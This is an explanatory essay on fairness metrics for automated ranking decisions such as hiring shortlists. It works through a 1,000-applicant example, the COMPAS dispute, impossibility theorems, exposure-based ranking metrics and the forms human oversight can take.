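# The ethics of fairness metrics and the case for human oversight of automated rankings

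## What is an automated ranking decision, and where can people take part in it?

In an automated ranking decision, software ranks people, and their order determines, or helps determine, how an institution treats them. Employers rank job applicants this way, lenders rank borrowers, universities rank candidates for admission, and public agencies rank people to investigate. The software, called a ranking system, gives each person a score and sorts people by score. The cut-off is the point in the list where the treatment changes, such as after the last place on a shortlist or below the lowest score that qualifies for a loan. Everyone on the list, above or below the cut-off, is a decision subject.

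Research on the fairness of such systems has grown fast, but *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) called its terminology "wildly inconsistent". The terms therefore need plain definitions before any argument.

### From target to shortlist

In hiring, for example, someone first decides what the system should predict. No database records who is a "good employee", so the employer needs a stand-in, called the target, such as performance review scores or the number of sales a person closed. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), treats this choice as especially critical because a biased target always distorts the predictions, while errors in other data about a person may not. A system trained on review scores learns the managers' prejudices along with their sound judgments. Customers' prejudices can likewise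 affect sales figures, even though those figures look more objective.

The choice of target can reverse applicants' places in a ranking. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) gives the example of eight invented university applicants, of whom the top four will get interviews. It ranks them in three ways using the same records. The first list ranks them by the sum of their school grades and two test scores, the second by predicted success in science and engineering degrees, and the third by predicted success in the humanities. The two applicants who lead the first two lists come joint last on the third, while the woman who comes last on the science list comes first on the humanities list.

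Next, developers train a model on whatever past cases they have data for, so that it learns which features went along with the target. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes the system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which scores the match between a job advertisement and a CV and shows recruiters the best-scoring candidates. The system learned from the positive or negative replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, because Jobindex does not find out who gets the job. In the 27 months of the study, 71% of those candidates did not reply. The score arguably reflects whether a candidate would welcome hearing about a job more than whether they would do it well.

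The next step is scoring. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), current hiring software extracts the text of each CV, turns it into a string of numbers and measures how close those numbers are to the job requirements, or else gets a recommendation directly from a large language model. A filter often runs first and removes people who lack, say, a work permit or a minimum credential, so they are never ranked. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns against hiding such rules inside an opaque score.

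Drawing the cut-off is harder than sorting, which is trivial. It often looks like simple arithmetic because the employer has time for only so many interviews and draws the line after that many names. The decision that follows affects the next round of data, since the employer learns only how the people it hired turned out.

The procedure around the model also affects which applications advance. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) ran 600 constructed pairs of CV and job through two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one procedure, the model gave a single verdict on each pair. In the other, two software agents, one for the employer and one for the candidate, exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, the two-agent procedure raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3%. It also rejected some applications that the single verdict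 had let through, and no adjustment of the single verdict's threshold reproduced its choices, so leniency alone does not explain the difference. An applicant's chance of reaching a human reader can therefore depend on how the procedure is designed, even when the applicant and the model stay the same.

### Scarce places

As Zehlike and colleagues stress, one person's outcome in a ranking depends on everyone else's. An applicant can fall ten places because ten stronger people applied. Unlike a ranking, a spam filter judges each message separately and could in principle let every message through.

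Correcting a ranking also takes an interview away from an identifiable person. Half of the eight university applicants are women, but the list based on grades and tests has only one woman in its top four. To make the top four match the pool, the admissions officer has to replace a man who scored 10 with a woman who scored 8. That man loses his interview, whether or not the swap is right.

A ranking also cannot give several equally suitable people the same position, as *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) points out. This matters more because readers concentrate on the top of the list. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) notes that in web search, results in high positions attract more clicks even when they are irrelevant. The attention a person can expect from a given position is called exposure.

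*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) shows that small differences in score can lead to large differences in attention. In its example, six people apply for a software job. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the average gap is 0.03. If attention falls off with the logarithm of the position, a common assumption, the women together receive about 45% less of it than the men. (The paper gives the figure as 30%, but its own formula yields 45%.) A hard cut-off has a larger effect. If the employer interviews only the top three, none of the women gets an interview, although the gap between the third and fourth candidates is only 0.01.

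A difference of a hundredth of a point between two candidates' scores means little unless the model is exceptionally good. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests that a system could show a tie when candidates are too close to separate, request a missing fact, or defer. A plain sorted list does none of this and hides near-ties.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. These are protected groups, such as men and women or two ethnic groups, whose members share a trait on which discrimination is unlawful or at least suspect. "Qualified" means truly able to do the job, whatever the score. Group A has 300 qualified people and group B has 80, but the employer cannot see who is qualified at the time. The system shortlists 380 people, with the following result.

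| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 300 | 80 |
| Shortlisted | 300 | 80 |
| Shortlisted and qualified | 240 | 64 |
| Shortlisted but not qualified | 60 | 16 |
| Rejected though qualified | 60 | 16 |
| Rejected and not qualified | 240 | 304 |

The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, which is 50% in A and 20% in B. The selection rate is the share of a group that makes the shortlist, which here is also 50% in A and 20% in B.

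Much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up the divisors used to calculate different rates. A false positive is an unqualified person the system selects. There are 60 in group A and 16 in group B. The false positive rate is this count divided by the number of unqualified people in the group, which gives 60 out of 300 in A (20%) and 16 out of 320 in B (5%). A false negative is a qualified person the system rejects. There are also 60 in A and 16 in B, but the false negative rate is the count divided by the number of qualified people, which gives 20% in both groups. The share of selected people who are qualified is also the same in both groups, at 80% (240 out of 300 in A and 64 out of 80 in B).

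Both sides of an argument about fairness could use this table. A place on the shortlist is equally good evidence of ability in both groups, and a qualified person in either group has an 80% chance of getting one. But a member of A is two and a half times as likely to be shortlisted as a member of B, and an unqualified member of A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified member of B.

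Much of this stems from the base rates, which are not facts of nature. Barocas and colleagues discuss a similar toy case where one group has lower job performance ratings. Managers may have marked that group down, or an unwelcoming workplace may have kept people in the group from doing as well as they could. The difference may also come from unequal schooling long before anyone applied, from some intrinsic difference, or from a mixture of all these. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanations are correct.

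A group's base rate can be measured incorrectly. An employer who relies on review scores might count 80 qualified people in group B when there are really 120, because managers underrated the other 40. The true base rate would then be 30%, and every figure that depends on it would change. A base rate can also be accurate but reflect past disadvantage. In that case, 80 people really can do the job today, but more could have if their schools had been better. Better measurement would fix only the first problem.

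### Where people can act

People can take part in this process at seven points. Three come before the system scores anyone: choosing the target, choosing a fairness metric (a formula that compares how the ranking treats groups or individuals), and setting the cut-off. Each of these choices affects all 1,000 applicants at once.

Once the list exists, a reviewer can examine particular people's results and change them. After the decision, a rejected applicant may appeal, and someone has to hear the appeal. Meanwhile, someone can monitor the totals for gaps that can't be seen in any single application, such as a selection rate of 50% for one group and 20% for the other. Someone may also have the authority to switch the system off.

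Human oversight, in the broad sense, covers all seven. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, has a narrower focus. It accepts that people can also act at the design stage and in later audits, but concentrates on real-time oversight because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

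That emphasis leaves a gap for rankings. If the employer's recruiters carefully read only the 380 shortlisted applications, they might catch all 76 false positives, but they would miss all 76 false negatives, who are among the 620 people below the cut-off. To find those people, someone has to read applications below the cut-off, hear appeals, or change one of the earlier choices.

Not everyone can take part at all seven points. Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta (2022), in *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings*, observe that a hiring manager may design the ranking formula, while job candidates have no say in it and lack the knowledge to evaluate it. The decision subject can start only the appeal, and only where the employer or the law provides for one.

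### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from control engineering, where a machine observes and acts in a repeating loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without that person's approval. A human on the loop receives updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently. With the human out of the loop, the system runs by itself, perhaps after some initial instructions. In hiring, these would be a recruiter who must approve each interview invitation, a recruiter who can stop invitations that otherwise go out automatically, and no recruiter at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so notices harm to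 an individual late.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A system that waits for approval and one that allows a short time for a veto may look nearly identical on a screen, but the person is a gate in the first and a switch in the second. A recruiter can be both for the same list. Nobody on the shortlist gets an interview until the recruiter acts, so the recruiter is a gate for those candidates. If everyone below the cut-off is rejected by default, the recruiter is at most a switch for them, and that is the role that matters for a false negative.

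The scheme also covers the early choices, because Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as a form of being on the loop, as long as people can revisit those limits while the system is in use. A cut-off that the employer reconsiders every season would qualify, but one that nobody can change after installation would count only as design.

None of these labels guarantees that the person makes any difference. On Baum and Laux's definition, someone who must click "approve" and always does so without looking is still in the loop, while an attentive person on the loop may give better protection. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began to use a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a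 machine produced it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems because it obscures who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. The loop terms are too entrenched to avoid, but these are the right things to ask of any employer who uses them.

The employer with 1,000 applicants thus faces two separate questions. The first is what would make the ranking fair, and whether selection rates of 50% and 20% are an injustice, an accurate reflection of who can do the job, or both. This question would remain even if no person ever intervened in the ranking. The second is who should do something about it, and what. Even if everyone agreed that the two rates should be closer, they would still have to settle whether a recruiter should move individual applicants up the list,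 the employer should change the target or the cut-off, or a regulator should decide, and whether any of the three would do it well.

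## What do fairness metrics measure in a ranking, and why do they conflict?

Most fairness metrics compare one rate between groups. They differ in whom they count and what they divide by, and the table of the 1,000 applicants has enough data to calculate the common ones. In the formulas below, P(shortlisted | A) is the probability that a member of group A is shortlisted. Any further condition after the bar narrows the group.

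### Selection rates

Demographic parity holds when the system selects the same share of every group:

P(shortlisted | A) = P(shortlisted | B)

The employer's shortlist fails because it takes 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To pass with 380 places, the employer would have to take 38% of each group, or 228 people from A and 152 from B. Only 80 members of B are qualified, so at least 72 of those 152 could not do the job, and at least 72 qualified members of A would miss out.

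The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American discrimination law, is looser than a requirement of equal selection rates. It requires the less successful group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. The employer selects 20% of B and 50% of A, a ratio of 40%. To pass, it would have to select 133 people from B and 247 from A, including at least 53 unqualified people from B.

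In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro object that demographic parity doesn't restrict which members of a group the system picks. An employer could choose carefully from A and at random from B and still satisfy parity. This can happen without ill will if the system has little data on B. They also object that parity rules out a perfect system. A system that picked exactly the 380 qualified applicants would take 300 from A and 80 from B, the same totals as now, and so miss parity by just as much.

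The complaint about perfect systems depends on the label "qualified" being accurate, though. If managers underrated 40 people in B, a system that reproduced their ratings exactly would be far from perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where it may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

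Conditional demographic parity leaves room for a difference that the employer can justify. It compares only applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect R, such as relevant experience:

P(shortlisted | A, R = r) = P(shortlisted | B, R = r), for every value r

Suppose 400 members of A have five years' experience and 200 do not, while in B 100 have it and 300 do not. If the system shortlists 74% of experienced applicants and 2% of the others in each group, it takes 296 + 4 = 300 people from A and 74 + 6 = 80 from B. These are the totals in the table, so the gap of 30 percentage points between the groups disappears when we hold experience constant.

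Experience may explain the gap or just hide it, depending on why so few members of B have any. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can game this metric through the choice of attributes, and recommends leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officers. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) points out that the groups shrink with every attribute added, which limits how many can be used in practice. It is feasible to compare people with the same income or people of the same height, but few people share both.

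In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, which gives the size of the gap instead of a pass or fail. One version, from *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), compares B's share of the selected with B's share of the rejected among people with the same R. For experienced applicants in the example, both shares are 20%. Wachter and colleagues meant the measure to help people examine possible discrimination, not to confirm it, and they warned that searching every combination of attributes would produce false alarms.

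### Error rates and the meaning of a score

Error-rate parity takes account of who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues proposed two versions. Equal opportunity holds when a qualified person has the same chance in every group:

P(shortlisted | qualified, A) = P(shortlisted | qualified, B)

This probability is the true positive rate (TPR), or one minus the false negative rate. It is 80% in both groups, so the employer's shortlist passes. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who are not qualified:

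P(shortlisted | not qualified, A) = P(shortlisted | not qualified, B)

Here the shortlist fails, with false positive rates of 20% and 5%.

A system that predicts perfectly meets both conditions, which is their main advantage over demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives employers a reason to collect better data. An employer whose system predicts well for A and badly for B cannot meet equalized odds through its accuracy on A, so it has to improve its predictions for B. Their method does not change the model. It sets a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes with a lottery between two cut-offs.

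However, the employer has trouble checking either condition because it sees only how its hires turn out. The false negative rate, which matters most to a rejected applicant, is the hardest to check. Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on all metrics that, like these, use only each person's group, score or decision, and true outcome. Two situations can produce identical figures even though one seems fair and the other does not, because the causes behind the figures differ.

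Calibration starts from the score. It holds when a given score means the same probability of being qualified in every group:

P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B), for every score s

Equal predictive value, also called predictive parity, applies the same idea to everyone above the cut-off at once:

P(qualified | shortlisted, A) = P(qualified | shortlisted, B)

This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it is 80% in both of the employer's groups. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail this condition. Suppose all shortlisted members of A scored 0.9 and all shortlisted members of B scored 0.7. Each score could indicate the same chance of being qualified in both groups, while 90% of A's shortlist was qualified and only 70% of B's.

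There is a strong case for calibration. Without it, anyone who uses the scores has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*). But calibration is a weak requirement. An employer could meet it perfectly by giving every member of A a score of 0.5 and every member of B a score of 0.2, which would rank all 600 members of A above the best applicant in B.

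A milder version of this happens in practice. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. Selecting from the top of the list therefore under-represents these groups.

| Metric | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% | No |
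| Equal opportunity | shortlisted and qualified ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | as above, plus shortlisted but not qualified ÷ all not qualified | 80%, 20% | 80%, 5% | No |
| Equal predictive value | shortlisted and qualified ÷ all shortlisted | 80% | 80% | Yes |

Individual fairness drops the groups and compares people directly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines it as a limit on how differently a system may treat two people x and y:

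D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for person x, D is the difference between two such sets, and d is how different the two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. A fixed cut-off breaks this rule whenever it falls between two near-identical applicants, because one is certain of an interview and the other has no chance. To satisfy the rule, applicants near the cut-off would have to be chosen by lottery.

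Somebody has to choose d, the measure of how alike two applicants are for the purposes of the job, and Hardt and colleagues remark that a suitable measure can be hard to find. They also prove that treating similar people similarly guarantees equal selection rates only when the two groups as a whole are close together on that measure.

### The COMPAS dispute

These metrics became publicly controversial because of COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have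 been labelled low-risk.

Northpointe replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, a property called equal predictive value. Other critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 of the defendants and found that everyone's figures were correct. The scores were approximately calibrated, and predictive value was equal at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but error rates differed between the groups across the whole range of cut-offs, including the 7 that some critics preferred to ProPublica's 4.

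She then showed that this was no coincidence, using an identity that takes only a few steps to derive. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN qualified people, and the system selects TPR × pN of them. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, because PPV is the qualified share of the selection. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not qualified gives the false positive rate (FPR):

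FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the employer's example, PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in both groups. For A, with a base rate of 0.5, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For B, with a base rate of 0.2, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Only the base rate differs between the groups on the right-hand side, so it accounts for the entire gap. It also accounts for the gap in selection rates, which are p × TPR/PPV, or 50% for A and 20% for B.

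The employer can close one gap only by opening another. It could shortlist 48 more unqualified members of B, which would raise B's false positive rate to 20%. Only half of B's shortlist would then be qualified, compared with 80% of A's. Or it could cut A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping predictive value at 80%. The identity means that A's true positive rate would then fall to 20%, so 240 of A's 300 qualified applicants would not get an interview.

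With COMPAS, the property that the score predicts is reoffending, and selection means a high-risk label. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the label had been equally reliable for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. (The base rates are themselves open to dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending in this context as future arrest, and arrests depend on policing as well as on conduct.)

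The error gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk label adds two years and the gap is 20 percentage points, people who would not reoffend serve an average of 0.4 years more in the group with the higher false positive rate. If the label brought help with avoiding reoffending instead of a longer sentence, the same gap would favour that group.

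### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. No scoring method can meet all three unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

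A little algebra shows why. Suppose that in both groups, qualified people have an average score of x and unqualified people an average score of y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. A base rate of 0.5 gives y = 1 − x, and a base rate of 0.2 gives y = (1 − x)/4. Both can be true only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means prediction is perfect, with every qualified person scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. If the two base rates are equal, there is only one equation, and it has many solutions. One of them is to give everyone the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for ranking people.

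Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can't even come close to meeting all three conditions unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. When base rates differ by only a point or two, the conflict may be too small to matter, but when they are 50% and 20%, it is large.

The theorem holds no matter how the scores are produced. A panel of recruiters who rated all 1,000 applicants by hand would face the same constraint, so replacing the software with people, or having people check it, cannot remove the conflict. People can only choose which condition to give up. Whether morality requires any of these conditions is a separate question.

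### Counting down the list

The metrics described so far treat the shortlist as an unordered set, so first place and 380th place count the same. If recruiters read from the top and stop when they get tired, order matters, and researchers have built metrics that account for it.

The simplest fairness metrics count how many members of each group appear near the top. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) calls a ranking fair if each group's share of the first k places falls between a set minimum and maximum. If the rule covers only the top ten, an employer could satisfy it by putting all the protected candidates in places eight, nine and ten.

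Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, closed the loophole by testing every prefix of the list, meaning the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. The test compares the number of protected candidates in each prefix with the number of heads from tossing a coin once per place, where the chance of heads is the target share of protected candidates. A prefix fails if the chance of getting that few heads or fewer is 10% or less. With a target of one half, ten tosses give two or fewer heads 5.5% of the time and three or fewer 17.2% of the time, so the first ten places need at least three protected candidates. By the same arithmetic, the first four places need at least one and the first seven need at least two.

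The paper's examples come from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. Searches for an economist and for a copywriter each returned one woman in the top ten. With a target of 40% women, both lists fail the test. The copywriter list fails at fifth place, because the test requires a woman by then and the only one is seventh. The economist list has a woman in first place and fails at ninth place, where the test requires a second.

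Each additional prefix tested adds a chance of a false alarm, so the researchers lower the significance level of each test to keep the overall risk at 10%. For a list of 100 with a target of one half, the level for each prefix falls to about 2%. The minimums above do not include this correction. Their algorithm repairs a failing list by filling the places from the top. It inserts the best remaining protected candidate where the minimum requires one, and otherwise takes the best remaining candidate from either group. The order within each group never changes. The target has to come from outside the method, for example from a law or a voluntary commitment.

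The coin model is slightly wrong because it ignores how each selection changes the pool of remaining candidates. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) instead models draws from the actual pool, using the hypergeometric distribution rather than the binomial. Suppose three of ten applicants to a conference belong to the protected group, and the organisers have admitted one of the three and one other person. The chance that the next person drawn is protected is now 2/8, because two of the eight remaining applicants are protected, whereas the coin model would still put it at 3/10.

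The correction makes the test stricter, and it matters when the shortlist takes more than about a tenth of the pool or the protected group is small. It also catches problems at the bottom of a list. In one ranking of university students by grades, women did so well that all of them were in about the top 70%, leaving only men below. The corrected test flagged that ranking as unfair, but the coin version did not.

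Neither version accounts for who is qualified. Suppose the employer sets the target at 40%, B's share of the applicants, and runs a single test at place 380. The coin version requires about 140 people from B and the corrected version about 142, but only 80 people from B are qualified. Both versions are demographic parity with an allowance for chance, so the same objections apply.

### Sharing out attention

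Exposure metrics usually give place r the weight 1/log₂(1 + r), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. If group A holds places 1 to 5 and group B holds places 6 to 10, A's weights add up to 2.95 and B's to 1.60. B then gets 54% of A's exposure, no matter how close their scores are.

Singh and Joachims describe two main ways to share exposure between groups. One gives each group the same average exposure. The other makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance, which in hiring is the share of employers who would find the candidate suitable. In their example of six software engineers, the men received about 1.75 times as much exposure as the women per unit of relevance. A single fixed order usually cannot make such figures equal between groups, so the method gives each person a probability of appearing in each position and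 then draws a ranking at random for each employer.

In that example, equal exposure lowered a standard measure of the ranking's usefulness to employers from 3.819 to 3.803, a drop of less than half a percent. Singh and Joachims then cut the women's relevance to between 0.01 and 0.03, so that hardly any employer would want them. The equal-exposure rule still produced the same ranking, which now gave roughly every second place to an unsuitable candidate. Exposure in proportion to relevance avoids this result, as long as the relevance scores are right.

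The way a metric compares the groups' exposures can also mislead. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) considers two candidates, one from each group, ranked by a fair coin toss. Neither group has an advantage, yet the ratio of their exposures averages 1.11, so an auditor who read anything above 1 as favouritism would wrongly find bias. The difference between the exposures averages zero, as it should.

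Sharing exposure between groups can also leave unfairness within a group, where the person listed first still gets far more attention than the one listed third. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore compare individuals. They argue that each person should receive attention in proportion to their relevance, and they accept that no single ranking can achieve this. So they keep a running total for each person over many rankings and aim for

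total attention ÷ total relevance = the same value for everyone

If two equally good candidates come first and second and then swap places in the next search, each receives a total attention of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Before each new ranking, the method finds the order that most reduces the accumulated differences between attention and relevance without lowering the ranking's quality beyond a set limit. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention, regardless of relevance, when people suspect that the scores are biased and cannot confidently correct them.

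This works for a taxi app that ranks the same drivers thousands of times, but it does much less for an applicant who wants one particular job, because that job will be gone by the next ranking. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) cites lists of job candidates as a case where each ranking may have to be fair on its own.

### Comparing pairs

Pairwise metrics do not use position weights. They measure how often a ranking places a person who should rank high above a person who should rank low.

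*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a pairwise fairness metric for a large recommendation system at Google, where the item that should rank high is the one the user clicks. Its example shows why pairs within a group and pairs across groups need separate counts. Groups A and B have three items each. In the ranking A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, the user wants A1. In the ranking A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, the user wants B1. Both times the wanted item ranks above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is 2/5. In the first ranking, A1 is below both other items from A but above two of the three from B. In the second, B1 is above both other items from B but below every item from A, because this ranking, unlike the first, places all of B below all of A.

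To find out which items users prefer, Beutel and colleagues ran an experiment on a small share of searches. They picked two relevant items at random and showed them in second and third place in random order, so that the system's own ranking could not influence which one users clicked. Unbiased measurement takes this kind of effort, and an employer could hardly do the same with every applicant.

For people, Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, compare two probabilities:

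P(a qualified member of A outranks an unqualified member of B)

P(a qualified member of B outranks an unqualified member of A)

A risk score trained on the COMPAS data, with "did not reoffend" as the good outcome, separated the two outcomes about equally well within each racial group, and slightly better for Black defendants (0.737 against 0.701, where 0.5 is chance). But when defendants were compared across groups, a white defendant who did not reoffend ranked as safer than a Black defendant who committed a new violent offence 81% of the time, while a Black defendant who did not reoffend ranked as safer than a white defendant who committed one only 60% of the time. The score was also well calibrated for both groups, so checking only calibration and accuracy within each group would have missed this problem.

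### What scores cannot do

A ranking system usually scores each person separately and then sorts people by score. Many developers have tried to build fairness into the scores, but Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) proved in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that this cannot always produce the best available balance between usefulness and fairness, even with unlimited data.

In a small example, three equally qualified people apply, one from group A and two from group B, and their records differ only in group. A fixed scoring rule gives the two from B identical scores, so it puts the applicant from A either above both of them or below both. If A comes first, A's exposure is 1 and B's average is 0.57. If A comes last, A's exposure is 0.5 and B's average is 0.82. The most even order puts A in the middle, with 0.63 for A and an average of 0.75 for B, but no fixed scoring rule can produce it. With two people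 from A and one from B, the most even order would put the person from B in the middle. The position that makes exposure most even depends on who else is on the list, and a score based on one person's record cannot reflect that.

Singh and colleagues proved that adding randomness to the scores does not fix this in general. Their theorems show only that bad cases exist, and in their experiments the loss was much smaller when usefulness counted for a lot more than fairness. As a remedy, they tested scoring people for relevance alone and then rearranging the list as a whole. A search that kept several promising partial orders came much closer to the best balance than scoring did, and did better than filling each place greedily from the top. This is a reason for employers not to certify the fairness of a scoring model in isolation.

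### Position and real benefit

Even a perfect solution to the exposure problem would only allocate places on a list, but applicants want jobs. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) criticise the field for treating position as a stand-in for benefit. If recruiters discriminate, equal exposure may change little. For example, if applicants from A and B get the same attention but recruiters call back one in five from A and one in ten from B, applicants from A are still twice as likely to get an interview.

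The value of a high place also depends on timing, since it is worth nothing after the employer has filled the vacancy. Early attention can lead to more attention, because clicks raise a person's estimated relevance, which raises their position in later rankings. Someone who starts low may never catch up, even if later rankings share exposure evenly. Patro and colleagues cite a user survey on online hiring in which the effect of fair-ranking algorithms depended heavily on context, such as the job description and the candidates' profiles.

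The attention weights may be wrong. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss and Sarvi, 2022) points out that items in a list affect one another, so for some rankings nobody can reliably estimate how much attention each item gets. Their method avoids showing those rankings, and in their tests it did so without making the results less useful or less fair.

In hiring, exposure metrics can obscure who gets an interview. The logarithmic weight falls only from 0.289 at tenth place to 0.279 at eleventh, so if an employer interviews exactly ten people, the metric treats the tenth and eleventh candidates as nearly equal, though only one of them gets an interview. Selection and error rates are a better guide when a firm cut-off decides the outcome. Exposure is more informative when recruiters browse a long list and stop when they like, but the employer should still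 check it against who gets called.

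## Can any metric tell us what is fair?

With base rates of 50% and 20%, no shortlist could pass all four metrics in the employer's table. This one fails two. Whether that makes it unfair depends on what the employer owes its applicants, and each metric is based on a different answer to that question.

### The claim behind each metric

Demographic parity rests on the claim that interviews are worth having and each group should get a proportionate share of them. Some people hold this view because they think groups have a right to such shares. Others distrust the evidence that fewer members of group B can do the job, and they should drop the demand if that evidence improves.

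Error-rate parity concerns the risk of being wronged. Every system makes mistakes, so anyone who could do the job runs some risk of rejection, and nobody should run a greater risk because of their group. Calibration concerns what a score means, so a score of 0.8 should be equally good evidence of ability whoever receives it. Individual fairness applies the old principle of treating like cases alike.

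That principle cannot settle which of the other metrics to use, because someone must first decide which similarity matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. Treating applicants alike leads towards error-rate parity if "alike" means that both can do the job, and towards calibration if it means that they have the same score.

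The moral claim behind a metric also depends on what the decision does to people. In bail, a false positive is a person who goes to jail but would not have reoffended, so equal false positive rates spread a serious harm evenly across groups. In hiring, a false positive is a person who gets an interview for a job they cannot do, so equal rates mean that unqualified people in each group have the same chance of an undeserved benefit. The employer's shortlist fails equalized odds because 20% of unqualified people in A get an interview, compared with only 5% in B. The 76 qualified applicants who lost their places to 76 unqualified ones have a stronger complaint, and qualified people in both groups ran the same risk of that.

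In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Fleisher cites a similar case from Clinton Castro, in which officials give free anger-management counselling to defendants rated as having a high risk of violence. Men get more false positives than women, just as Black defendants did with COMPAS, but unneeded counselling does not seem to wrong anyone.

### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) asks whether violating a fairness metric can ever be enough to make a predictor unfair. He describes a predictor that nobody could call unfair, then checks which metrics it violates.

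Everyone in a population receives a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as that person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, so no other method could be expected to predict better.

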